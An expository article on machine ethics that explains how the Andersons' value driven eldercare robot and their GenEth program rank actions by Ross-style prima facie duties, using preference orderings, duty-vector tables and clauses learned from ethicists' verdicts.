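# Formal models of moral agents that rank actions by duty

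## Duties, orderings and machines that reason about ethics

Machine ethics is the field concerned with making machines behave ethically toward people. Some researchers describe a moral agent mathematically, as one that scores each available action against each of its moral duties, ranks the actions by those scores, and does the one ranked first. Suppose a care robot brings a patient her medication and she refuses it. The robot can warn her about what may happen if she misses the dose, notify a supervisor, or wait. Waiting respects her decision but may leave her in pain by the evening. Notifying the supervisor makes that less likely but interferes with her decision. Warning her interferes less but is also less reliable protection. Someone has to specify how the model uses these considerations to choose one action.

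### Ross's prima facie duties

The modern form of the idea that an agent has several duties at once, none of them absolute, comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). He argued against two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions. The ideal utilitarians, chiefly G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible.

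Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, argued against Kant by imagining that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident by breaking the promise. Plainly he should help them. He also argued against the utilitarians, imagining that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with everything else equal. A utilitarian would have to break the promise. Ross thought that on reflection we would not accept this, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking the promise.

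Ross himself explains the accident case by saying that the promise creates one duty and the victims' distress creates another, and that in these circumstances the second is "more of a duty". He called such duties *prima facie*. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a mere first impression, whereas he meant a duty that stays in force even when a weightier one overrides it. A person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress still had a duty to keep it. From here on, "duty" means a standing moral reason that a stronger one can override.

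Ross listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises, not lying), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but did not claim the list was complete. He later included justice and self-improvement under beneficence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic duties rather than seven.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross held that when prima facie duties conflict, the right act is the one, among all those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He did not think anyone could find this act by adding up. He did believe that some duties are generally more stringent than others, with not harming people normally coming before benefiting them, and keeping promises normally coming before promoting the general good. But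 a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm, and he thought there were no general rules for estimating how much each duty weighs in a given case.

Ross compared judging an act to judging a poem. A poem is beautiful in some respects and not in others, and nobody works out its overall beauty from these by logic. Similarly, the agent studies the situation and arrives at a "considered opinion (it is never more)". Even in the example with the 1,000 units, where Ross assumed that good comes in definite amounts, he denied that we can measure them accurately.

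John Rawls complained that a theory like Ross's is only "half a conception", since discussion ends when the duties have to be weighed against each other. It is debatable whether this is a fault in a theory of human morality, and Ross would have replied that the facts are untidy. But it is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to program a robot. A model that ranks actions by Ross's duties always needs a rule that takes conflicting duties as input and gives a verdict, and Ross thought nobody could supply one.

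### The vocabulary of orderings

Such a rule usually compares actions in pairs, and the terms for describing the result come from the theory of preference. Here, "preferred" means "ethically preferable" and does not refer to what the robot would like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), "better than" seems to have the same structure whether or not it reflects anyone's wishes.

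Suppose that the robot is choosing among its three actions and that missing this dose would seriously harm the patient. If the rule ranks notifying above warning, notifying is *strictly preferred* to warning, and warning cannot also be strictly preferred to notifying. If the rule ranks two actions equally, they *tie*. If it does not rank them against each other at all, even as equals, they are *incomparable*. Ties and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the robot has no reason to pick one action over the other. Slightly improving one of the actions can help tell them apart. If warning and notifying were tied, a somewhat gentler warning should now rank higher. If they were incomparable, it may well not. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who cannot say whether the death of one friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances is unlikely to be able to decide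 after learning that one of the acquaintances is slightly older.

An ordering is *complete* when, for every pair of actions, either one is strictly preferred or the two are tied. A preference is *transitive* when it carries over along a chain, so that if notifying is preferable to warning, and warning to waiting, then notifying is preferable to waiting. When an ordering is complete and both its preferences and its ties are transitive, the robot's actions can be ranked in a single list, with tied actions sharing a place. One could then replace the ordering with one number for each action. A *best* action is one that is at least as good as every other.

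A robot can choose an action without a complete ranking of its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others does not need to rank the other four. Even when no action is best, there may be an *unbeaten* action, meaning one to which no other is strictly preferred. If warning and notifying are incomparable and both are preferable to waiting, neither is best but both are unbeaten, so the robot can do either without passing over an action that its rule ranks higher.

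A finite list of actions always contains one that no other action beats, provided that strict preference has no *cycles*, or chains of strict preferences that return to where they started. To find such an action, a search can start anywhere on the list and repeatedly move to an action that is strictly preferred to the current one. Without cycles, the search never returns to an action it has left, so with *n* actions it stops after at most *n* − 1 moves, and it can stop only at an action that nothing beats. This proof doesn't use transitivity, so a rule that violates transitivity can still guide choice as long as it has no cycles.

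The list has to be finite. *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2010) gives a counterexample for infinite lists. The options are the points on a circle of radius 1, and each point is beaten by the one a distance of 1 further clockwise along the circumference. The circumference is 2π, which is irrational, so no number of steps of length 1 returns to the starting point. There are therefore no cycles, yet every point is beaten by another. This problem does not arise for a robot choosing among three buttons, but it might for one choosing among all possible speeds or angles.

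Cycles are the more serious danger, and they can come from a rule that looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers for how attractive each ball is and assuming that she notices a difference of 2 but overlooks a difference of 1.

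| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Between boxes 1 and 2 the only difference she notices is in red, and it favours box 1. Between boxes 2 and 3 it is in green and favours box 2, and between boxes 3 and 1 it is in blue and favours box 3. Every box loses to another one. The trouble comes from the overlooked differences: each of them passes for a tie, and ties of that sort do not carry over along a chain. (A thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, have the same property. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, and anybody can taste the difference between the first and the last.)

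The boxes could equally be the actions "warn", "notify" and "wait", and the colours three duties. If a robot compares the actions in this way, counting only differences above some threshold, each action is beaten by another, and the search described above would never end. If a fourth action were preferable to all three, the robot could choose that one despite the cycle. But comparing actions duty by duty does not in itself rule out cycles, so whoever designs the rule has to check for them.

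### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Many machines behave acceptably without comparing possible actions. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four ways in which a machine can be an ethical agent, and *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates them with examples. An *ethical-impact agent* is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that hands out the right amount and an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot when the ground is near.

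An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Models that rank actions by duty describe explicit agents. A medication dispenser that rings for a nurse four hours after a missed dose is an implicit agent, because its designer did the moral reasoning and the device only runs a timer. A robot is an explicit agent if it represents the harm of a missed dose and the patient's refusal as separate items and compares its actions on both. Moor allows that in some cases the difference may be one of degree.

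Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that Moor never defines "moral agent" in his scheme, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They write of "ethical machines" instead. Here, "agent" means whatever selects the actions, which leaves open the later question of whether such a machine is a moral agent in the way a person is.

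### The Andersons' programme

The models that the following sections examine most closely grew out of work that Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began in the 2000s. Among the symposium papers on machine ethics that AAAI (2005), an association of AI researchers, published is *Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*, which the Andersons wrote with Chris Armen. One of the two theories was utilitarianism about pleasure. For each action the program takes every person affected and multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, for instance) by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results,

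$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{\text{persons}} \text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability},$$

and the action with the highest total is the right one. This is already a machine that scores and ranks. Its ordering is complete and transitive for the simple reason that every action ends up with a single number.

The Andersons thought that summing pleasures was a good starting point but not enough, because it can favour sacrificing one person for the others and ignores what people deserve for their past actions. They preferred a theory with several prima facie duties, but Ross had left no procedure for resolving conflicts between them. The Andersons therefore limited the problem to a single dilemma in medical ethics, where they saw more agreement among experts than elsewhere. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should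 the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal? They took the three relevant duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and doing good. Ross's own list does not include autonomy. A learning program then extracted a rule for weighing the three duties from cases where the Andersons believed ethicists agreed on the answer.

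Two prototypes, MedEthEx and EthEl, used the rule. MedEthEx asked a user about the case, gave an answer with a justification, and left the decision to the human. EthEl acted on its own, reminding patients to take their medication and deciding whether to notify an overseer when they ignored the reminders. A doctor would enter when the dose was due, how much harm missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with the same details for the benefit the patient could lose. As the hours passed, the program raised the scores for reminding and notifying and lowered those for doing nothing, until the rule ranked an intervention highest. A patient's refusal could therefore stand for much longer when the medication was nearly harmless to skip than when it was vital.

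The Andersons wanted explicit agents in Moor's sense partly because they hoped principles would carry over to cases nobody had foreseen. They also wanted people to be able to question a machine's justification as well as its behaviour, which is possible when the machine holds its principle explicitly and can cite it. With Beishui Liao, they later gave a mathematical definition of such a robot, the value driven agent.

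In these models, the agent takes in a description of the situation and a list of available actions. It scores each action on every duty, uses a rule to turn the scores into an ordering, and performs an action that no other action beats. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* gives a more general definition that also covers systems without duties. It defines an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, an "ethical encoding" (such as a set of rules or utilities) and the available actions, and returns the set of actions it recommends. The output is a set because several actions may tie or be incomparable at the top. The set can also be empty. This happens when a rule recommends only unbeaten actions and the three available actions form a cycle, each beaten by another.

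## Situations, actions and the table of duty values

The value driven agent is a reasoner of this kind whose parts all have mathematical definitions. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) wrote the definitions in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* to describe an existing robot. The Andersons had built it with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, to look after an elderly person.

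The robot is a Nao, a plastic humanoid just under two feet tall that costs about $9,000, according to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*. It began with three duties and now has seven. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson believed that their early prototype was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Apart from the Andersons' work, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) mentions only one project that had given a robot moral principles, its authors' own. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of the robot.

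The robot has six possible actions:

- *Charge*: recharge the battery.
- *Remind*: tell the patient that a dose is due, fetch the medication and bring it to her.
- *Engage*: try to get a response from a patient who has not moved for some time.
- *Warn*: tell her that the robot will notify an overseer if she goes on refusing or not responding.
- *Notify*: alert the overseer.
- *Seek task*: return to a position where the robot waits for something to do.

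Each of these actions involves many smaller movements, such as walking across the room, which the Andersons do not count as ethically significant in themselves. Charging is on the list of moral choices because the robot clearly has a duty to maintain itself, as Michael Anderson says in *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021). That duty should come first when nothing else is pressing, for example, but not when the patient might come to great harm while the robot maintains itself.

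### What the robot can represent

The agent's *language* lists everything that the model has a name for. Liao and colleagues write it as

$$L = (Atom, A, D),$$

where *Atom* is the set of perceptions, *A* the set of actions and *D* the set of duties.

The robot has ten perceptions, each either true or false. Two concern the battery ("low battery" and "fully charged"), and one concerns the clock ("medication reminder time"). "No interaction" and "persistent immobility" describe the patient. The other five record whether the robot has already reminded, engaged or warned her, and whether she has refused medication or ignored a warning.

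The seven duties are to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect the patient's autonomy and prevent persistent immobility.

A *situation* is a complete assignment of true or false to the perceptions. If *P* is the set of perceptions that are true, the situation is

$$S = P \cup \{\neg p \mid p \in Atom \setminus P\}.$$

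A situation consists of the true perceptions and the negation of every other perception. Ten perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. The paper's main example is S₁, in which it is time for a dose, the robot has reminded the patient, she has refused, and the battery is full. The other six perceptions are false, so the robot has not yet warned her.

The ten perceptions describe a sickroom only coarsely. They have no value for "unknown", so if the robot's microphone misses a refusal, "refused medication" is false, just as it would be if the patient had agreed. None of them represents how much the dose matters. A designer could use a doctor's estimates, as in EthEl, to decide when one of the perceptions becomes true, but skipping a vitamin and skipping a heart drug are the same situation whenever all ten perceptions have the same values.

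Because five of the perceptions record past events, the robot can carry out a sequence of steps without a plan. When it warns the patient, "warned" becomes true, and in this new situation a different action may rank first. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that the robot works out what to do every hundredth of a second.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imagined day in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medication later. The robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs the small benefit of the dose at that point. Later, a doctor's instructions imply that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. The robot reminds him again and, when he ignores the reminder, fetches a nurse. It then returns to its charger because its battery is low. The robot arrived at this sequence, which no one had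 programmed, by sorting its actions again each time the scores changed.

### Duty vectors and the action matrix

In a given situation *S*, each action α receives one whole number for each duty. Together these numbers form its *duty vector*,

$$v_S(\alpha) = (v_{S,\alpha}(d_1), \ldots, v_{S,\alpha}(d_n)).$$

A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means the action violates it, and zero means neither. The definition allows any whole number, but the robot's values range from −2 to 2, where 1 stands for "some" and 2 for "much".

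In *GenEth*, the paper on their program for developing ethical principles with ethicists, Anderson and Anderson (2014) distinguish a *feature* of an action, such as harm, from the duty attached to it. When the duty is to minimise a feature, the duty's value is the feature's value with the sign reversed, so a 1 under "minimise harm" is good for the patient. If failing to notify the overseer involves one degree of harm and one degree of respect for autonomy, its vector on the corresponding duties is (−1, 1).

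The *action matrix* of a situation, M_S, collects the duty vectors of all the available actions. Below is the one that Liao and colleagues give for S₁, without the columns for minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility, where every action scores 0:

| | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
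| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

(Strictly, they define the matrix as a set of vectors, so two actions with identical scores would merge into one element. It is safer to keep the action's name attached to each row, as their own table does.)

According to the "warn" row, warning the patient helps prevent harm to her but falls somewhat short on doing her good and intrudes somewhat on her autonomy. It does not affect the other four duties. According to the "charge" row, charging helps maintain the robot's readiness but violates, to some degree, the duties to minimise harm and to do good, presumably because the robot does nothing about the missed dose while it charges.

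Some of the entries are surprising. Charging gets a 1 for readiness even though the battery is already full. Reminding and charging both get −1 for doing good, while looking for another task gets 1. There are possible reasons for this (she has just refused, so a second reminder may only annoy her), but the model doesn't include them. Anderson and Anderson hold that, ethically, an action is nothing more than the degrees of its relevant features. Two actions with the same duty vector are therefore morally equivalent for the agent, even if they differ in other ways.

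The same action can score differently in another situation. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give a table in which reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1. No action in the table affects harm. These values fit a moment when a dose has just come due and nobody has mentioned it, and the robot reminds the patient. In S₁, by contrast, she has already refused, and reminding is the only action that scores below zero on commitments.

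All the parts of the agent are now in place except one. Liao and colleagues define a *value driven agent* as

$$Ag = (L, SIT, M_{SIT}, \pi),$$

where *L* is the language, *SIT* the set of situations and M_SIT the set of their action matrices. The last part, π, is the *principle*, a rule that takes two actions and determines from their duty vectors whether the first is ethically preferable to the second. The robot uses it to sort the rows of the matrix and performs the action that comes first. In S₁ that is "warn".

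### Where the numbers come from

Filling in every matrix by hand would take 1,024 × 6 × 7 = 43,008 numbers. Instead, the project's ethicist supplied a set of examples, each pairing a situation with its action matrix, and the robot uses a *decision tree* derived from them. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the perceptions, in which each answer leads either to another question or to duty values.

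A tree has to give an answer in situations that the ethicist never considered, and the examples may not determine that answer. In the published tables, for example, charging has a readiness value of 1 when the battery is full and 2 when it is low. Suppose these were the ethicist's only two examples. A tree that tests whether the battery is low, and returns 2 if it is and 1 if it isn't, reproduces both. So does a tree that tests whether the battery is fully charged, and returns 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't. With a half-charged battery, the first tree gives 1 and the second gives 2. More examples would resolve this disagreement, but there are so many combinations of perceptions that the tree will always have to extrapolate to some of them.

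The duties and the scale also come from the ethicist, through a dialogue with the GenEth program. The program requires consistent verdicts, so an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another that has the same features to the same degrees. If the ethicist stands by verdicts that break this rule, either one case has an unrecorded feature that the other lacks, or the scale is too coarse to show a difference of degree.

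Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the second possibility with a car that can take control from its driver. Values from −1 to 1 were enough for the first three cases. In the fourth, a bale of hay lies in the lane ahead, and another vehicle is so close behind that it will hit the car if the driver brakes suddenly. This case required scales from −2 to 2 for preventing collisions and preventing harm to people. The care robot's scale for respect for autonomy also widened. It ran only from −1 to 1 in an earlier set of duties for medication reminders, and notifying the overseer scored −1 in the Andersons' example. In S₁ notifying scores −2, which leaves −1 for warning. The number of steps on a scale therefore depends on the distinctions the ethicist has needed so far, and a new case can add more.

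Most of the moral judgement in the model goes into these choices, before the principle compares any actions. The table for S₁ alone eliminates half the actions. One action *dominates* another when it scores at least as well on every duty and better on at least one. Charging dominates reminding and engaging. Warning dominates notifying because it scores better on autonomy and the same on every other duty. Any rule that ranks an action above the ones it dominates will put charging, warning or seeking a task first. Such a rule will rank warning above notifying whether or not it treats autonomy as more important than harm.

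That last result depends on one number in the table. Warning the patient and notifying the nurse both get 1 for minimising harm, although one might expect a nurse to protect the patient better than a warning she can ignore. If notifying got a 2 instead and nothing else changed, the robot's published principle would rank notifying first.

The principle is still needed to choose an action in S₁, because warning, charging and seeking a task each score better than the others on some duty, and the table does not determine which duty should prevail. But the scores determine whether there is a conflict at all, and how hard it is.

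### When the battery reads both low and full

The definition of a situation requires every perception to be true or false, but doesn't require the perceptions to be consistent with each other. In 256 of the 1,024 situations, the battery is both low and fully charged. The decision tree would still produce numbers for these, because it only looks up truth values. Of the two small trees above, the one that tests for a low battery would give charging a 2, and the other would give it a 1. The original robot treated all its perceptions as facts, so it had no way to detect the contradiction.

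Liao and colleagues add a step that settles the situation before the tree is consulted. In their example it is again medication time, and the patient has had her reminder and refused, but the battery reads both low and full. They also add an eleventh perception, "battery abnormal", which is true. The robot provisionally assumes that both battery readings are correct and that the battery is normal. It then applies three rules:

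1. If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
2. If the battery is fully charged and not abnormal, it is not low.
3. The battery is abnormal.

The method is *assumption-based argumentation*. An argument consists of a conclusion and the assumptions behind it, and it attacks another argument when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. Rule 3 needs no assumptions, so nothing can attack it, and it defeats the assumption that the battery is normal. Rule 2 needs that assumption, so it fails. Nothing else attacks the low reading, so it stands and, by rule 1, defeats the full reading. The robot ends up in a consistent situation in which the battery is low, abnormal and not fully charged.

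Without the fault signal, the low reading would defeat the full one by rule 1, and the full reading would defeat the low one by rule 2. Either could be accepted, but not both, so the method would not single out one situation. The rules also treat the two readings differently. A low reading always counts against a full one, but a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is normal. Someone had to choose this asymmetry, and it seems a sensible precaution, because an unnecessary trip to the charger usually does less harm than a robot that stops working halfway to the patient.

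Once the situation is consistent, the tree generates a new action matrix. Three of its 42 numbers differ from those for S₁, all under readiness. Charging rises from 1 to 2, while reminding and engaging fall from −1 to −2. Seeking a task stays at −1, so with a low battery it counts as less of a threat to readiness than reminding does. Warning the patient still ranks first, so the robot does not go to its charger.

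### A table of duties is not a table of outcomes

Liao and colleagues call an action's duty vector its "ethical consequences", but the vector does not describe what happens after the action. A table of outcomes would do that. For the action "warn", it might list "she takes the pill at nine" in the column for a patient who is willing to change her mind, and "she is in pain by the evening" in the column for one who isn't. Someone would still have to judge how good or bad each outcome is.

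Some robots work from predictions of this sort. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes one that uses a "Consequence Engine", an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, to predict the results of its own actions and those of others nearby. The value driven agent has no such simulation. The 1 that a warning gets for minimising harm already includes whatever the ethicist expects to happen after it. That 1 could stand for a minor discomfort that the warning will almost certainly prevent or a serious danger that it might prevent, and the table does not show which.

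A table of duties can easily include reasons that have little to do with results. Notifying the overseer gets −2 for autonomy whether or not anything bad comes of it, because going over the patient's head is an intrusion even if she is grateful the next day. Ross thought of promises in much the same way. Someone who prefers to rank actions by their outcomes could reply that the intrusion is itself part of the outcome. That is possible, but the robot then needs a score for the intrusion as well as for the pain, which brings back most of the duties.

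The more practical difference appears when the facts change in a way that no perception covers. If the overseer has gone home for the night, for example, a simulation that included the overseer could show that notifying would achieve nothing. The value driven agent would keep giving notifying a 1 for minimising harm until somebody added "overseer absent" to its list of perceptions and the ethicist supplied examples that included it.

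## Learning a principle from cases that ethicists have judged

GenEth, the program that helps an ethicist settle on duties and a scale, also produces the principle for comparing two actions. The ethicist describes dilemmas and decides which action is better in each, and the program looks for a rule that fits all the verdicts. Ross thought no such rule existed, but the Andersons hope that if ethicists agree about enough cases, some rule will fit their judgements, even if none of them could have stated it.

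Anderson and Anderson restrict the method to dilemmas on which ethicists agree, because they think machines should not make decisions where experts disagree. They don't expect this to exclude much. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) argues that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat them than about how people should treat one another.

### From verdicts to clauses

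GenEth compares actions in pairs. It subtracts one action's duty vector from the other's to get a *differential*, which records how much better or worse one action does than the other on each duty. Subtracting the worse action's vector from that of the action the ethicist prefers gives a *positive case*, and reversing the subtraction flips the signs to give a *negative case*. Each verdict therefore provides one case that must satisfy the rule and one that must not.

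The main demonstration is the car that can take control from its driver. It has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent harm to people. There are only two actions, taking control and leaving the driver in control. These are the six cases, with their positive differentials:

| Case | Better action | Collisions | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
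|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object lies ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
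| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. A person is in front of the car, and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

For the drifting driver, the scores are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) for taking control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) for leaving the driver in control. The ethicist prefers taking control, so subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives the positive case, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Reversing the signs gives the negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). The first value is 0 in both cases because the two actions each score 1 for preventing collisions.

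Some of these scores are hard to defend. The harm at stake is 4 when another vehicle is about to run into the back of the car, but only 2 when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The principle that GenEth learns still gives the right verdict in both cases, because it only requires a difference of at least 1.

A principle in GenEth is a list of clauses. For each duty, a *clause* sets the lowest differential it will accept. Action *a*₁ is ethically preferable to *a*₂ if it reaches every minimum in at least one clause:

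$$p(a_1, a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \cdots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,1}) \vee \cdots \vee (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,m} \wedge \cdots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,m}).$$

Here Δ*d*ᵢ is the differential on duty *i*, *v*ᵢ,ⱼ is the minimum that clause *j* sets for it, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A minimum at the bottom of the range excludes nothing, so one can omit it from the written clause. Clauses set no maximums, so doing better on a duty can never make an action fail a clause.

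### Learning from the driving cases

GenEth finds the clauses by *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules for a relation from examples where it holds and examples where it doesn't. The program begins with one clause whose minimums are all as low as possible, so that every action counts as preferable to every other. It raises the minimums step by step until no negative case satisfies the clause. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause, again with the lowest possible minimums, and raises those until the clause admits no negative case but admits at least one of the remaining positive cases. It keeps adding clauses until every positive case satisfies at least one.

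When the ethicist enters the case of the driver who has moved into a clear lane, there are only three duties: collisions, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2, and the starting clause is (−2, −2, −2). The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Both have zeros for collisions and lane, so only a higher minimum for autonomy can separate them, and raising it by one step is enough. The principle becomes (−2, −2, −1), or "autonomy ≥ −1". Taking control reduces autonomy by two degrees in all six cases, so a car with this principle would not intervene in any of them.

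The drifting driver shows that this is too permissive, because it wrongly counts leaving the driver in control as preferable. It also rejects taking control, the action that should be preferable, because that action fails the minimum for autonomy. The program raises the minimum for lane-keeping in the existing clause and adds a second clause to cover taking control, which gives ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). An action is now preferable if it is at most one degree worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping.

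The hospital case adds two duties, to keep to the speed limit and to prevent harm, but doesn't change the principle. Leaving the driver in control is equal on lane-keeping and better on autonomy, so the existing clauses rank it higher.

The first two clauses would also leave the driver in control in front of the bale of hay, for the same reason, but there the ethicist wants the car to take over. The differential for leaving the driver in control is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). The program excludes it by adding a minimum of −3 for harm to the clause that protects the driver's autonomy, and admits taking control by adding a third clause, "collisions ≥ 1". Four degrees of harm look like a much better reason to take over than one degree of collision, and the clause "harm ≥ 1" would have separated the cases just as well. The program can't determine from the numbers which difference persuaded the ethicist.

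From all six cases, GenEth arrives at five clauses:

1. lane ≥ 1; or
2. collisions ≥ 1; or
3. harm ≥ 1; or
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1; or
5. lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1.

"Harm" here means the duty to prevent harm, so a positive number means better protection. The clause about speed contains the hospital exception. Slowing down a speeding driver is preferable unless it is two or more degrees worse at preventing harm, as it is when a passenger urgently needs a doctor. The long final clause favours the driver by default. Taking control lowers autonomy by two degrees in these cases, so only leaving the driver in control can satisfy the clause, and only if this is no more than one degree worse on lane-keeping, speed and harm.

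### When two verdicts clash

Because GenEth requires consistent verdicts, a contradiction between two cases can lead to a new duty. Suppose the ethicist had described the hospital case only by autonomy and speed, then added a case with the opposite verdict, in which another driver speeds just as much, but for fun. Leaving the driver in control would have a differential of 2 on autonomy and −2 on speed in both cases, so any set of minimums would be met by both or by neither. Adding a duty to prevent harm resolves the contradiction, because only the first driver has a passenger who needs a doctor.

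If the cases differ only in degree, as when one driver is far over the limit and another is slightly over, the ethicist needs a wider scale instead. The program then starts again from a clause with the new, lower minimums and relearns the principle from all the cases so far.

GenEth also infers a duty to increase a feature if the better action has more of it, and a duty to reduce the feature if the better action has less. In the hospital case, the better action breaks the speed limit, so applying this rule mechanically would produce a duty to break the speed limit. The ethicist therefore has to check the inferred duties, which the program displays for confirmation.

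### Complete and consistent, on six cases

Anderson and Anderson call the learned principle *complete* because it endorses every positive case, and *consistent* because it endorses no negative case. Both terms describe only how the principle handles the cases from which the program learned it. On any other case, the principle may give no verdict or a bad one, and it may even rank each of two actions above the other. Anderson and Anderson call its verdicts on untested cases provisional, and say that more driving cases would probably refine it.

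The six cases fit more than one principle. The pedestrian case required the clause "harm ≥ 1", which taking control in front of the bale of hay also satisfies. The collision clause is therefore unnecessary, and deleting it leaves four clauses that are as complete and consistent as the original five.

The two versions disagree on other cases. Suppose the driver is about to bump into a bollard, and the car could prevent this only by braking so hard that it would injure a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt. Taking control is then one degree better on collisions, say, and two degrees worse on both autonomy and harm. The published principle supports taking control, because its collision clause sets no limit on harm, but its harm clause also supports leaving the driver in control. The four-clause version supports only leaving the driver in control. The training cases give no reason to prefer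 either version.

An ethicist who disagrees with a verdict can correct it by adding the case with the opposite verdict. Suppose a driver is only slightly over the limit, and that continuing to speed scores −1 for speed while slowing down scores 1. The car should then take over under the clause that allows it to slow drivers down. An ethicist who thinks the car should not interfere can add this as a seventh case. To fit it, that clause needs a minimum of 3 for speed instead of 1, and the clause that protects the driver's autonomy needs a minimum of −2 instead of −1. The car then leaves the mild speeder alone but still stops the reckless driver. This process resembles *reflective equilibrium*, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

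### The Ethical Turing Test

A principle could reproduce all of the project's own verdicts and still seem wrong to other ethicists. To check for this, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine thinks by whether its answers could pass for a person's. They compared the actions that GenEth's principles select with those that ethicists choose in the same dilemmas. They chose ethicists rather than ordinary people to hold the principles to the highest standard.

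Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned its principles. The driving questions included all six training cases and only two new ones. In one new case, the driver is slightly over the limit. In the other, a lone driver brakes for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle behind.

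The five ethicists agreed with the principles in 123 of 140 answers (88%). One of them, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual scores from 75% to 89%. GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, so choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time.

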